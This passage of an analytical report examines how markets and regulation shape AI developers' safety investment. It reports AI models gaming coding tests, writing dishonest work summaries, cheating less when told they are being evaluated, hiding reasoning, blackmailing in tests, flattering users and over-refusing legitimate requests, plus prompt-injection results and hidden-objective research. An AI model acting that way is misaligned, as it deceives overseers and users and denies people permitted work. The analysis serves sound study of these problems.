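| 1.4 for the deployer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.6 for the deployer | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| 1.6 for the deployer and 1 for the developer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 for the deployer and 2 for the developer | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In this example, floors that apply only to the deployer reduce safety if they are between 1.5 and 2. Lower floors don't give the developer a reason to drop its investment, and higher ones require more safety than the market was providing. Adding a floor of 1 for the developer prevents it from dropping its investment, so safety returns to 2.

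The last row shows that well-chosen floors for both parties can double safety and increase both profits. The parties could promise each other these higher investments, but each would then gain by investing less than it promised. A law that binds both prevents this. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation, although a company could also want rules because they burden its competitors.

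They prove that some floor for the deployer alone will backfire in this simple model whenever both parties receive part of the revenue. The range of harmful floors is wider when the developer's share is larger. They find the same effect in numerical tests where the AI has two properties, performance and safety. In one set of these tests, when only the deployer faced a floor, the developer invested only in performance and left safety to the deployer. In another example, with one developer and three deployers in different fields, a floor for the deployers reduced safety in two of the fields.

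### Why only one of the models predicts backfiring

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the earlier model's simpler costs and its lack of competition and detailed bargaining over fees. The timing of the bargaining seems especially important. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the parties fix their shares of revenue before anyone invests, so the developer's share doesn't shrink when the deployer has to spend more on safety. The developer can therefore leave safety work to the deployer without paying for it.

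In Tsoy's model, the parties negotiate the fee after the developer has invested. A deployer that needs to do more training gains less from the AI and will pay less for it, so the developer bears part of any cost it passes on. Deployers train a poorly trained model further even without a floor, so the floor doesn't give the developer a new opportunity to rely on them.

A small change to the example confirms that the bargaining matters. Suppose the developer invests first, and the two then split the revenue left after the deployer's safety costs. Without regulation, the developer still raises safety to 1, but the deployer now raises it to 3, and the developer again keeps 3. If the law requires the deployer to reach 2.4, again 80% of the unregulated level, a developer that invests nothing keeps only 1.92, so it has no reason to cut its investment and the floor doesn't backfire.

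Real contracts have features of both economic models. Developers usually post a price, and a small deployer pays that price regardless of how much it must spend on its own safeguards. A developer can then do less safety work without refunding anyone, as in the model by Laufer and colleagues. But a deployer that can easily switch developers will compare each one's price plus the cost of the safeguards its model needs, which restores the pressure Tsoy describes. Backfiring is therefore most plausible when deployers depend on one developer or can't tell how much work a model needs until they have built their product on it. Neither paper tests its prediction against the effects of an actual law.

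### What both models leave out

In both models, safety improves gradually with spending. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic harm and assumes that accident costs are small compared with the rest of the business. The formula for N therefore doesn't cover spending to prevent a disaster that could bankrupt the developer and its customers. A company that can't lose more than it owns would probably spend less than the formula predicts.

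The main versions of both models also have only one developer. Tsoy sketches a market with several and expects competition to lower fees but leave safety investment unchanged, provided that deployers find it hard to switch. If switching were effortless, developers would undercut each other until none earned anything from its customers. Deployers might instead use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. If nobody had given that model extra safety training, each deployer would have to do all of that training itself, and safety would generally be lower because no developer would be doing work that benefited every deployer.

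Hidden defects are a more serious omission. Both models assume that everyone knows how safe the AI is when they make their decisions. In practice, many deployers don't know this, because vendors give them no error rates and testing is expensive. If a deployer can't see the result of a developer's safety training, it won't pay a higher fee for it, and the developer loses its main reason to invest. So the models probably overestimate investment in properties that are hard to measure. They are more reliable for defects that deployers quickly notice and lose money on.

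Finally, both models assume that regulators can enforce a floor perfectly. In the earlier example, a deployer that ignored a floor of 3 and stayed at 2 would save about $0.33 million. If regulators caught one violation in ten, the fine would have to exceed $3.3 million to make compliance worthwhile. Regulators would also have to measure the safety level themselves, with the same testing costs that prevent many deployers from measuring it.

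## Which alignment properties buyers reward, ignore or resist

A developer can charge more for fixing a defect only if the organizations that deploy its AI notice the defect and lose money because of it. Developers are therefore more likely to improve an alignment property when deployers can see its failures and bear the losses.

| | The deployer bears most of the loss | Others bear most of the loss |
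|---|---|---|
| The deployer can see the failure | False statements, ignored instructions, code that games its tests, prompt injection | Unequal error rates that the deployer has measured |
| The deployer can't see the failure | Misconduct by agents in rare conditions | Unequal error rates that nobody has measured |

Developers should invest most in the properties at the top left. Deployers would also pay to prevent rare misconduct by their agents if they could tell which model was less prone to it. They usually can't, so a developer earns little by reducing it. When others bear the loss from a failure, a deployer has little reason to pay to prevent it, even after a test has revealed it.

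How buyers treat an alignment property can change when they are liable for failures or have better information about them. American employers, for example, bear some of the loss from unequal selection rates because they are liable for discriminatory hiring. A company may never learn that a prompt injection made its agent leak a file, but published attack rates let buyers compare models before anything leaks.

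Some alignment properties cost the deployer money when they work as intended. For example, a refusal that protects a third party can also stop a paying customer from finishing a task. Deployers would pay to have less of these properties, so developers probably face pressure to weaken them.

### What business buyers compare

Business buyers want accuracy from an AI tool more than privacy, output quality, speed or any other feature, according to AlphaSense's *The 2026 State of AI for Business and Finance* (2026). AlphaSense sells AI research tools and promotes what it calls "decision-grade AI", so the finding suits its marketing. It also surveyed people already engaged with AI, who have had more chances than most to encounter errors. But their experience makes the ranking believable, because they can see false statements and lose time to them. Bad AI output had caused problems for 62% of them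 at least once, and 79% of AI users checked the output always or often.

Buyers' choices may not match their stated preferences. In the same survey, 46% measured AI's value mainly by productivity gains. That measure can leave out the damage errors cause, so a fast, error-prone tool could score higher than a slower, accurate one.

Developers' advertising also hints at what buyers reward. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with improvements in coding, reasoning and vision, followed by clearer communication, output up to 30% faster than the previous version's, and a lower price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Safety and alignment come later, after science and engineering. This order suggests which features Anthropic expects customers to compare, but customers may still care about safety. Airlines rarely advertise their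 safety records, yet passengers would avoid an airline that had frequent crashes.

### Defects that developers have reduced

Test-gaming in code was an early case of a developer reducing a defect that buyers had complained about. Programmers complained that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, passed tests by writing code that handled only the test cases. Three months later, in *Introducing Claude 4*, Anthropic announced that its new models were 65% less likely to use such shortcuts on tasks prone to them. Programmers could see the defect by reading the code, and they had to repair it themselves.

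Newer models are also more honest about their work. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports from Anthropic's system card that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries of its own coding 65.2% of the time, and Claude Fable 5 did so 4.6% of the time. These figures exaggerate the progress over time, because Sonnet is a smaller, cheaper class of model than Fable.

Resistance to prompt injection has improved over several releases. In the Gray Swan results described earlier, the success rate of repeated attacks fell by about two thirds between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and by a similar proportion between OpenAI's Sol and Astra. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark. In September, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it reported. Astra was also better than Sol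 at heeding warnings and avoiding unintended outcomes in office work.

Progress on false statements is harder to quantify. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI found that Astra made fewer false statements than Sol. But Stanford HAI cites a benchmark on which the hallucination rates of 26 leading models ranged from 22% to 94%. That benchmark measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one, so the rates are much higher than a user would see in everyday work. The range still shows that a developer can sell a leading model without fixing this defect. Some buyers may not know about it, and others may care more about what the model gets right.

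These improvements fit the prediction, but customers may not have caused them. A more capable model can make fewer mistakes without extra alignment work. Capability is a weaker explanation for dishonest summaries, because a model that can write a program can usually describe it truthfully.

### Misconduct that deployers can't see

Some properties that buyers can't observe have worsened. In Anthropic's figures, compiled by cheema, a model's awareness of being tested shaped one of its choices in 32% of safety-audit transcripts for Opus 5, rising to 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's Astra also mentions a possible test more often than Sol did and reveals less of its misconduct in its written reasoning.

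Neglect is only one possible reason. A more capable model is probably better at recognizing a test, whatever its developer does. Anthropic also built the method that produced these figures, probably without any customer asking for it. The method checks for signs of test awareness inside the model as well as in what it writes.

An outside test suggests how a buyer could be misled. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes running Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt a model to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. On one task, peralice then added a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave.

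| Model | Cheated without the sentence | Cheated with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

A buyer who saw only the results with the sentence would conclude that the new version had cut cheating by 87%. Without the sentence, it still cut cheating, but only by 40%.

Some of the cheating was hard to detect even for someone looking for it. peralice at first thought the automated grader had wrongly flagged honest runs, because Fable's account of its work was convincing, but then found that the numbers in the account differed from those in its code. peralice calls the research, which took a couple of days, very tentative. The task in the table was the one that had seemed most revealing in earlier work. Fable 5.2 may also have suspected it was being tested without being told, in which case its rate in ordinary work could be higher than 34%.

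Deployers would bear much of the loss from this kind of cheating, so they have a reason to pay for less of it. But a developer that has cut it by 40% can't easily prove that to them, and one whose model behaves better only on tests can appear to have cut it by more. Fixes for visible defects may or may not also reduce hidden misconduct.

### Unequal errors and the research that companies publish

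Equal error rates are the clearest example of a neglected property. Developers report tests of bias less consistently than tests of capability, and Stanford HAI adds that the standardized data needed to track progress on fairness, privacy and explainability doesn't exist, so there is no way to show a trend for fairness like the one for prompt injection. The lack of data may result from weak demand, since only 30% of organizations in the trust survey considered fairness a relevant risk.

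Improving other properties can also make fairness worse. Stanford HAI cites studies in which training that improved one aspect of responsible AI consistently degraded others. For example, improving privacy reduced fairness. A developer that measures only what its customers reward may not notice such losses.

Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 on bias and slightly better on political even-handedness. At least one large buyer, the US government, requires political neutrality in the language models it buys, but no comparable buyer demands equal error rates for benefit claimants.

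Published research gives a rough picture of where companies direct their effort. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five leading AI companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, while their attention to problems that arise in use, such as bias, declined.

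The decline in bias research fits the prediction, but Strauss and colleagues also list hallucination among the subjects with significant research gaps, although buyers care about it more than almost anything else. Companies may keep this work to themselves, because a method that makes a model more accurate is worth money and publishing it would help competitors. Counts of papers are therefore a poor guide to investment in the properties that customers reward most.

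In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams tried to get around this problem by considering what companies had reason to research as well as what they published. They reviewed work by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024 and identified three areas with few or no papers and little prospect that companies would gain stronger incentives to study them. These were multi-agent safety, which concerns what happens when several AI systems interact; safety by design, which aims to build systems that researchers can show to be safe from the start; and "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehavior.

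Anthropic has since done prominent work on model organisms. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and had several teams try to discover it. At least one developer has therefore done such research, though Delaney and colleagues may have been right that buyers wouldn't pay for it.

### Refusals that block a customer's task

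A safeguard can't perfectly separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so it blocks some of both. Suppose a model receives 1 million requests, 1,000 of them from criminals, and a safeguard blocks 90% of the criminal requests and 1% of the others. It stops 900 criminal requests and 9,990 legitimate ones. If each wrongly blocked request costs a customer $2, and each criminal request would have cost its victim $1,000, the safeguard prevents $900,000 in harm at a cost of about $20,000. It is clearly worth having, but customers pay for it and the benefit goes to outsiders, so customers have a reason to choose a competitor without it.

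Public agencies encounter the same problem. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The agency was using the general commercial model, which Anthropic had not adapted to government work. Anthropic and its partners then changed the setup to suit the agency.

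Anthropic's recent models show how hard it is to satisfy customers without weakening protection:

- Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.
- Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable answers to harmful ones somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.
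- Anthropic found that, of the models it compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with security tasks that were harmless or could serve either good or bad purposes. It also refused malicious requests least often.

The Opus 5.5 security tests excluded the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies to the finished product. Anthropic has temporarily made some of these safeguards stricter than it would like, and is working to make them block fewer harmless requests. So although the model itself refuses less, customers also get a separate filter that blocks more. Developers can adjust a filter more easily than a trained model, so changing the filter is a convenient way to respond to complaints.

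A developer can also sell two versions, as in the previous section's ten-customer example. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same model, but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. This gives legitimate specialists what they need, but the safety of outsiders then depends on how well Anthropic checks applicants.

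Customers object especially strongly to restrictions they can't see. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, recounts that Anthropic originally planned to limit Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI, in a narrow set of cases, without telling the user. It would have altered the request or steered the model internally. After a "massive negative reaction", Anthropic abandoned the secrecy within 48 hours but kept the restriction. When a filter catches such a request now, the user can see that an older model, Opus 4.8, has taken over.

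Deployers can resist corrections to a system as well as refusals by it. British police chiefs, for example, reversed an increase in the match threshold that had left them with fewer leads.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has resisted a developer's limits more forcefully than any other known customer. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a defense contract worth up to $200 million. The contract prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare", but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see how the department used Claude.

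In the fall of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He threatened either to designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defense work, or to use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge* that OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

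Part of Anthropic's case was that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake would be. On surveillance, the company argued that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. In both cases, Anthropic was refusing to let a customer knowingly accept a defect that put outsiders at risk. It repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

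The department argued that the government decides how to use lawful force and that no supplier should have a veto. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in court, makes the same argument. It accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but objects to one that becomes embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The objection is serious because voters can remove a president but not a company's management.

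The department also feared that Anthropic would interfere. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the company could disable or change Claude in the middle of an operation. He cited a time when an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. He later claimed that Anthropic wanted the department to call it in real time for permission to make exceptions. Anthropic suggested that the episode with the contractor was a misunderstanding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to the contractor's use of Claude.

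Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, but a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against it 2–1 on 25 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

| | San Francisco, August | Washington, September |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation of a product by "any person", whatever the motive |
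| Whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude | It cannot access or alter a model already in use | It shapes each new version through training, and the department needs new versions |
| Why the department acted | To punish Anthropic for criticizing the government | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The courts disagreed less about the technology than it seems. Lin found that a deployed model doesn't change by itself, and that the department and cloud providers test each new version before approving it. The appeals court considered future versions, observing that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". It didn't claim that Anthropic had a hidden switch. Testing should catch a new version that refuses common military tasks, but it may miss one that refuses only in rare conditions.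 Other buyers have the same difficulty with rare misconduct. Government lawyers had told Lin that AI models were too large and opaque to evaluate like a piece of hardware.

The appeals court accepted that Anthropic meant well, but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also worried that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

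The panel had already shown signs of deferring to the government. In April it refused to suspend the designation during the case. In the order, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in wartime procurement. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two of the three judges questioned at a May hearing whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all.

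Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic made a similar argument on 13 October when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, claiming that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

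The commercial lesson for other developers depends only partly on the final ruling. Lin noted that the department is free to choose its AI vendor, so it could have dropped Anthropic without any designation. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. But the government remained interested in its products. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and by April officials were discussing how to use Mythos. A developer with an unusually capable model can keep limits that would lose a developer with a weaker model all of its government work.

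### Excessive agreement

Buyers have mixed incentives to reduce excessive agreement because whether it hurts a deployer depends on how it uses the model. Users can see the agreement, but many experience it as good service. A firm that asks a model to find flaws in its business plan loses money if the model praises a bad plan. A company that sells a companionship app may earn more when its users feel flattered, and the users bear the consequences of bad decisions.

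User approval can lead training astray, as OpenAI found with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It released the update on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it a few days later because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have favored agreeable answers. The small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for excessive agreement and released the update anyway.

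Lost sales can't have caused the withdrawal, because a few days was too short for many customers to leave. Public ridicule and concern about vulnerable users are better explanations. By contrast, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users wanted the older model back because they missed its warmer manner, and OpenAI quickly restored it for paying subscribers. These users may have valued GPT-4o's warmth more than its tendency to agree with them, but a developer that responds to such complaints can't easily keep the warmth and remove the agreement.

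Business use gives developers a stronger reason to reduce excessive agreement. Anthropic reports markedly less of it in Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6, but adds a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. A model trained not to flatter may become too discouraging, which users notice at once.

### Customers, regulators, reputation or conviction

Developers can make the same improvement for different reasons. If they are responding to customers, the improvement should follow complaints and help sales. If they are responding to regulators, it should match a legal duty, and if they are protecting their reputation, it should follow bad publicity. Conviction is most plausible when a company keeps a safeguard that costs it money.

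| Investment | Most likely cause | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Less test-gaming and prompt injection | Customers | More capable models may fail less often anyway |
| Visible restrictions in Fable 5 | Customers | The complaints were also bad publicity |
| Withdrawal of the GPT-4o update | Reputation | OpenAI may have acted out of concern for users |
| Research on models with hidden goals | Conviction | It may later help Anthropic sell agents or satisfy regulators |
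| Anthropic's two limits on military use | Conviction | They may attract employees and other customers |

The last row has the strongest evidence that a developer acted from conviction, because Anthropic kept the limits after learning what it would lose by doing so. Even so, the decision could also have been commercial, since a reputation for keeping promises could be very valuable to a company whose other customers trust it with sensitive data.

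The table omits regulators because the law specifically required few of these properties when the developers acted. Regulators may still have influenced the developers. Deng and colleagues note that regulation can lead companies to build up their responsible AI work before it takes effect, because it signals what the law will require. Investment made this early looks voluntary from the outside.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro gives up some hacking skill

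To limit misuse, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model in October 2026. The two tests don't predict this choice. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The change benefits victims of cyberattacks, most of whom aren't Moonshot's customers. It also makes the model less useful to security firms that use it to test their own defenses.

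K3.1 Pro kept about five sixths of the improvement it would otherwise have made over the previous model, which had scored 33%. A buyer who upgrades still gets a model that is much better at hacking, and most buyers don't need that ability. Moonshot therefore gave up little revenue, so this is a weak counterexample to the prediction.

Moonshot publishes its models' weights, so anyone can download and run them. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can add a filter later or cut off a criminal's account, but Moonshot can do neither once someone has a copy. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one of the few protections that stay with the model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that, before the release, the UK AI Security Institute warned that open models' growing hacking skills create "a persistent and irreversible risk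 of misuse".

Moonshot also had reasons to protect its reputation. According to The Decoder, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused it of using the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable to train Kimi K3, and of having access to Nvidia chips subject to American export controls. A company facing such accusations may want to show foreign customers and governments that it is responsible. Moonshot could also have made the decision out of fear of regulation at home or abroad, or a sincere wish to prevent attacks. These motives would be easier to tell apart if Moonshot still left the material out when doing so made a later Kimi model fall behind a competitor on a skill that many customers pay for.

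## Whether commercial demand could produce aligned AI

Customers have probably helped push developers to reduce test-gaming and prompt injection. Some people expect the same pressure to solve alignment as a whole, including for future systems that could do enormous damage. Their argument has four steps, and each faces an objection.

| Step in the argument | Objection |
|---|---|
| Misaligned models cost customers money | Third parties bear part of the cost |
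| Customers notice | A model may only appear safe |
| Developers of misaligned models lose sales | The worst failures may come after the sale, and a model used only by its developer has no outside buyer |
| The fixes customers pay for also prevent dangerous misconduct | Training may change behavior only in situations like the ones it covered |

Harm to third parties explains why buyers neglect unequal error rates. The other objections apply even when customers bear the whole loss.

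### Versions of the argument

The most optimistic people believe in "alignment by default", meaning that ordinary training techniques will produce aligned AI without special effort. Others expect those techniques to fall short but think competition to sell reliable products will lead developers to fix the remaining problems. A more cautious version of this view also relies on familiar regulation, such as liability law, safety standards and audits.

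Customers probably give developers information as well as money, because millions of users will run into failures that a developer never thought to test for. This is one reply to the objection that it is unclear what commercial demand adds when developers already have a powerful reason not to build AI that might kill them.

Some people also predict that customers and regulators will influence an AI's values more than its developer's own beliefs do, because a company that ignores its customers tends to lose them to competitors. This prediction assumes that AI improves gradually, with no company reaching human-level general intelligence far ahead of the rest. It also assumes that researchers have solved the technical problem of giving an AI the values its developer chooses, so it gives no reason to expect that they will solve it.

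Another version relies on society more than on customers. Its supporters argue that governments, journalists and company boards would never allow the release of a system with, say, a 10% chance of destroying humanity. A company that wants to win the race to advanced AI should therefore invest heavily in alignment, or it won't be able to deploy what it builds. Supporters cite early 2020, when the United States went from largely ignoring covid to locking down within weeks. They concede that the public response to AI may be just as clumsy, but expect it to be strong enough to block a system whose safety is in doubt.

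### Alignment taxes and windfalls

An alignment tax is the money, time or performance that a developer gives up to make a system aligned as well as useful. An alignment windfall is safety work that pays for itself, usually within a year. A common example is training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This training costs money, but it made language models more helpful as well as less harmful, so developers had a commercial reason to adopt it.

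Whether a fix is profitable can depend on how many customers the developer has. In the invented example from earlier sections, cutting the error rate from 5% to 3% loses money for a developer with one customer but makes money for a developer with ten, as long as the customers can see the improvement.

Startups could turn more safety work into windfalls by selling it. *ai safety needs startups* argues that a safety product turns an unfamiliar research question into a budget decision, which large organizations know how to make. This should work well for products such as security testing, because buyers already worry about attacks, but less well for products that address risks buyers don't believe in. Startups also tend to plan only a few months ahead, and one that discovers a windfall has a reason to keep it secret from competitors.

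AI is making some defects cheaper to fix. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten defects, including deception, excessive agreement and giving in to users who try to bypass a model's safeguards. The agents searched the literature, proposed a method and trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single processor, then used the test results to improve the method. The agents' best methods also worked on tests they hadn't trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

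If fixes become that cheap, even weak demand could justify them. But the agents needed benchmarks to measure their progress. Chen and colleagues contrast the defects the agents worked on with harder problems, such as supervising AI whose work people can't reliably judge. The alignment tax is therefore falling for defects that developers can already measure, but defects that customers can't see may remain expensive to fix.

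### Models that only appear safe

Customers can reward only the behavior they observe, and many would be content with a misaligned model that seemed to do good work. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed 0% misconduct on Anthropic's misalignment tests, but had recognized that it was being tested.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to distrust Sonnet 4.5's good results. Anthropic had trained the model on scenarios resembling a test in which a model can blackmail someone, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations unlike those scenarios, it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A buyer comparing only the two models' blackmail scores would have found almost no difference.

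Reading a model's written reasoning used to give developers, and some customers, a second way to check it, but that check is becoming less reliable. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites sources who say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading account of it.

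Better inspection could restore the link between safety and sales. Lindsey's team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models and now concentrates on uses that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months. One of these is monitoring a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. If outside auditors could do this reliably, a developer might prove that its model was safer and charge more for it.

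### Lost sales may come too late

Customers mostly influence developers by finding a defect and then complaining or leaving, which leads the developer to fix it in the next version. This worked for Claude Sonnet 3.7's test-gaming because programmers could repair the bad code and wait three months for a better model. It can't work for a failure that bankrupts the customer or permanently harms the public, because the developer would lose sales only after the harm was done.

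A developer might prevent such a failure if it expects to pay for it. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that President Trump and others who foresee a safe future for AI point to possible civil or criminal liability. A disaster could also destroy much of the value of investment in AI, which Goldman Sachs expects to exceed $7 trillion over five years.

But investors also want a return, which gives developers a reason to move quickly. When Mills wrote in September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations in the trillions of dollars. They had to keep improving their models to justify those prices and to stop customers from switching to open-weight models, which can be cheaper and which some customers consider safer. A developer that delays a release for safety work may lose customers who never learn which problems the delay prevented.

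People in the industry disagree about whether developers can reconcile the two pressures. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, doesn't believe anyone can safely scale AI and thinks the top companies should stop using their computing power to improve models. Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the software company Palantir, believes people can work out how to scale AI safely, partly through open models.

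### Whether alignment training carries over

Customers mostly complain about everyday failures, so the market argument depends most heavily on its last step, that fixing these failures also makes models behave well in rare and dangerous situations. If it does, customers could pay for safety without knowing it. Experiments on how alignment training generalizes provide some evidence about this step, though none used actual customer complaints as training data.

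Kutasov and colleagues first tried the most obvious fix, training a model on cases like the ones it had failed. In their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 had a chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime in a fictional setting, and it did so 22% of the time. They then compared several kinds of training.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct on the tests |
|---|---|---|
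| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misconduct in separate audits of other situations. Training on the advice conversations, in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI only talks about it, did better in those audits, although the conversations looked much less like the tests. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Before training, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that rewriting, misconduct on the tests was 19%.

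In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a further test, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

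These results support the market argument in one respect. The advice conversations needed about 1/28 as much data as the largest set of test-like dilemmas, so a developer trying to save money might choose the fix that generalizes to new situations. But Anthropic could distinguish the two fixes only because it audited situations that the training hadn't covered. A developer that checked only the behavior its customers had complained about would have found them equally good.

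Developers can't rely on satisfied customers to reveal gaps in safety training. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats. That had been enough for models used mainly for conversation, but it didn't prepare Claude to act as an agent with access to tools. Customers who were happy with a chatbot couldn't have told Anthropic how the same training would work in an agent.

Two models can receive the same alignment training and learn different values from it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models different documents about how they should behave, then trained them on identical examples of good behavior. The values the models learned depended on which documents they had been given. If customers pay only for the behavior in the examples, their demand does not determine what the model will do in other situations.

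OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result from a similar method. OpenAI trained a model on documents about misaligned AI, and the model became less aligned in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after OpenAI trained it to reason. In more realistic chat and agent tests, models scored much the same whether the documents were about aligned or misaligned AI. OpenAI calls these early results and thinks other versions of the method might work better. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so OpenAI's result doesn't refute Anthropic's, but it suggests that the benefit depends on details that researchers don't yet understand.

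Anthropic's later assessment is also cautious. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Opus 4.5. Those methods may have made misbehavior rarer, but Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have still attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

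Demand for more capable models can also work against alignment. Much of the recent progress in capability comes from reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to cheat when cheating earns a higher score. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods prevent this. Customers who pay for better coding agents therefore encourage both the kind of training that can lead to cheating and the work to remove it.

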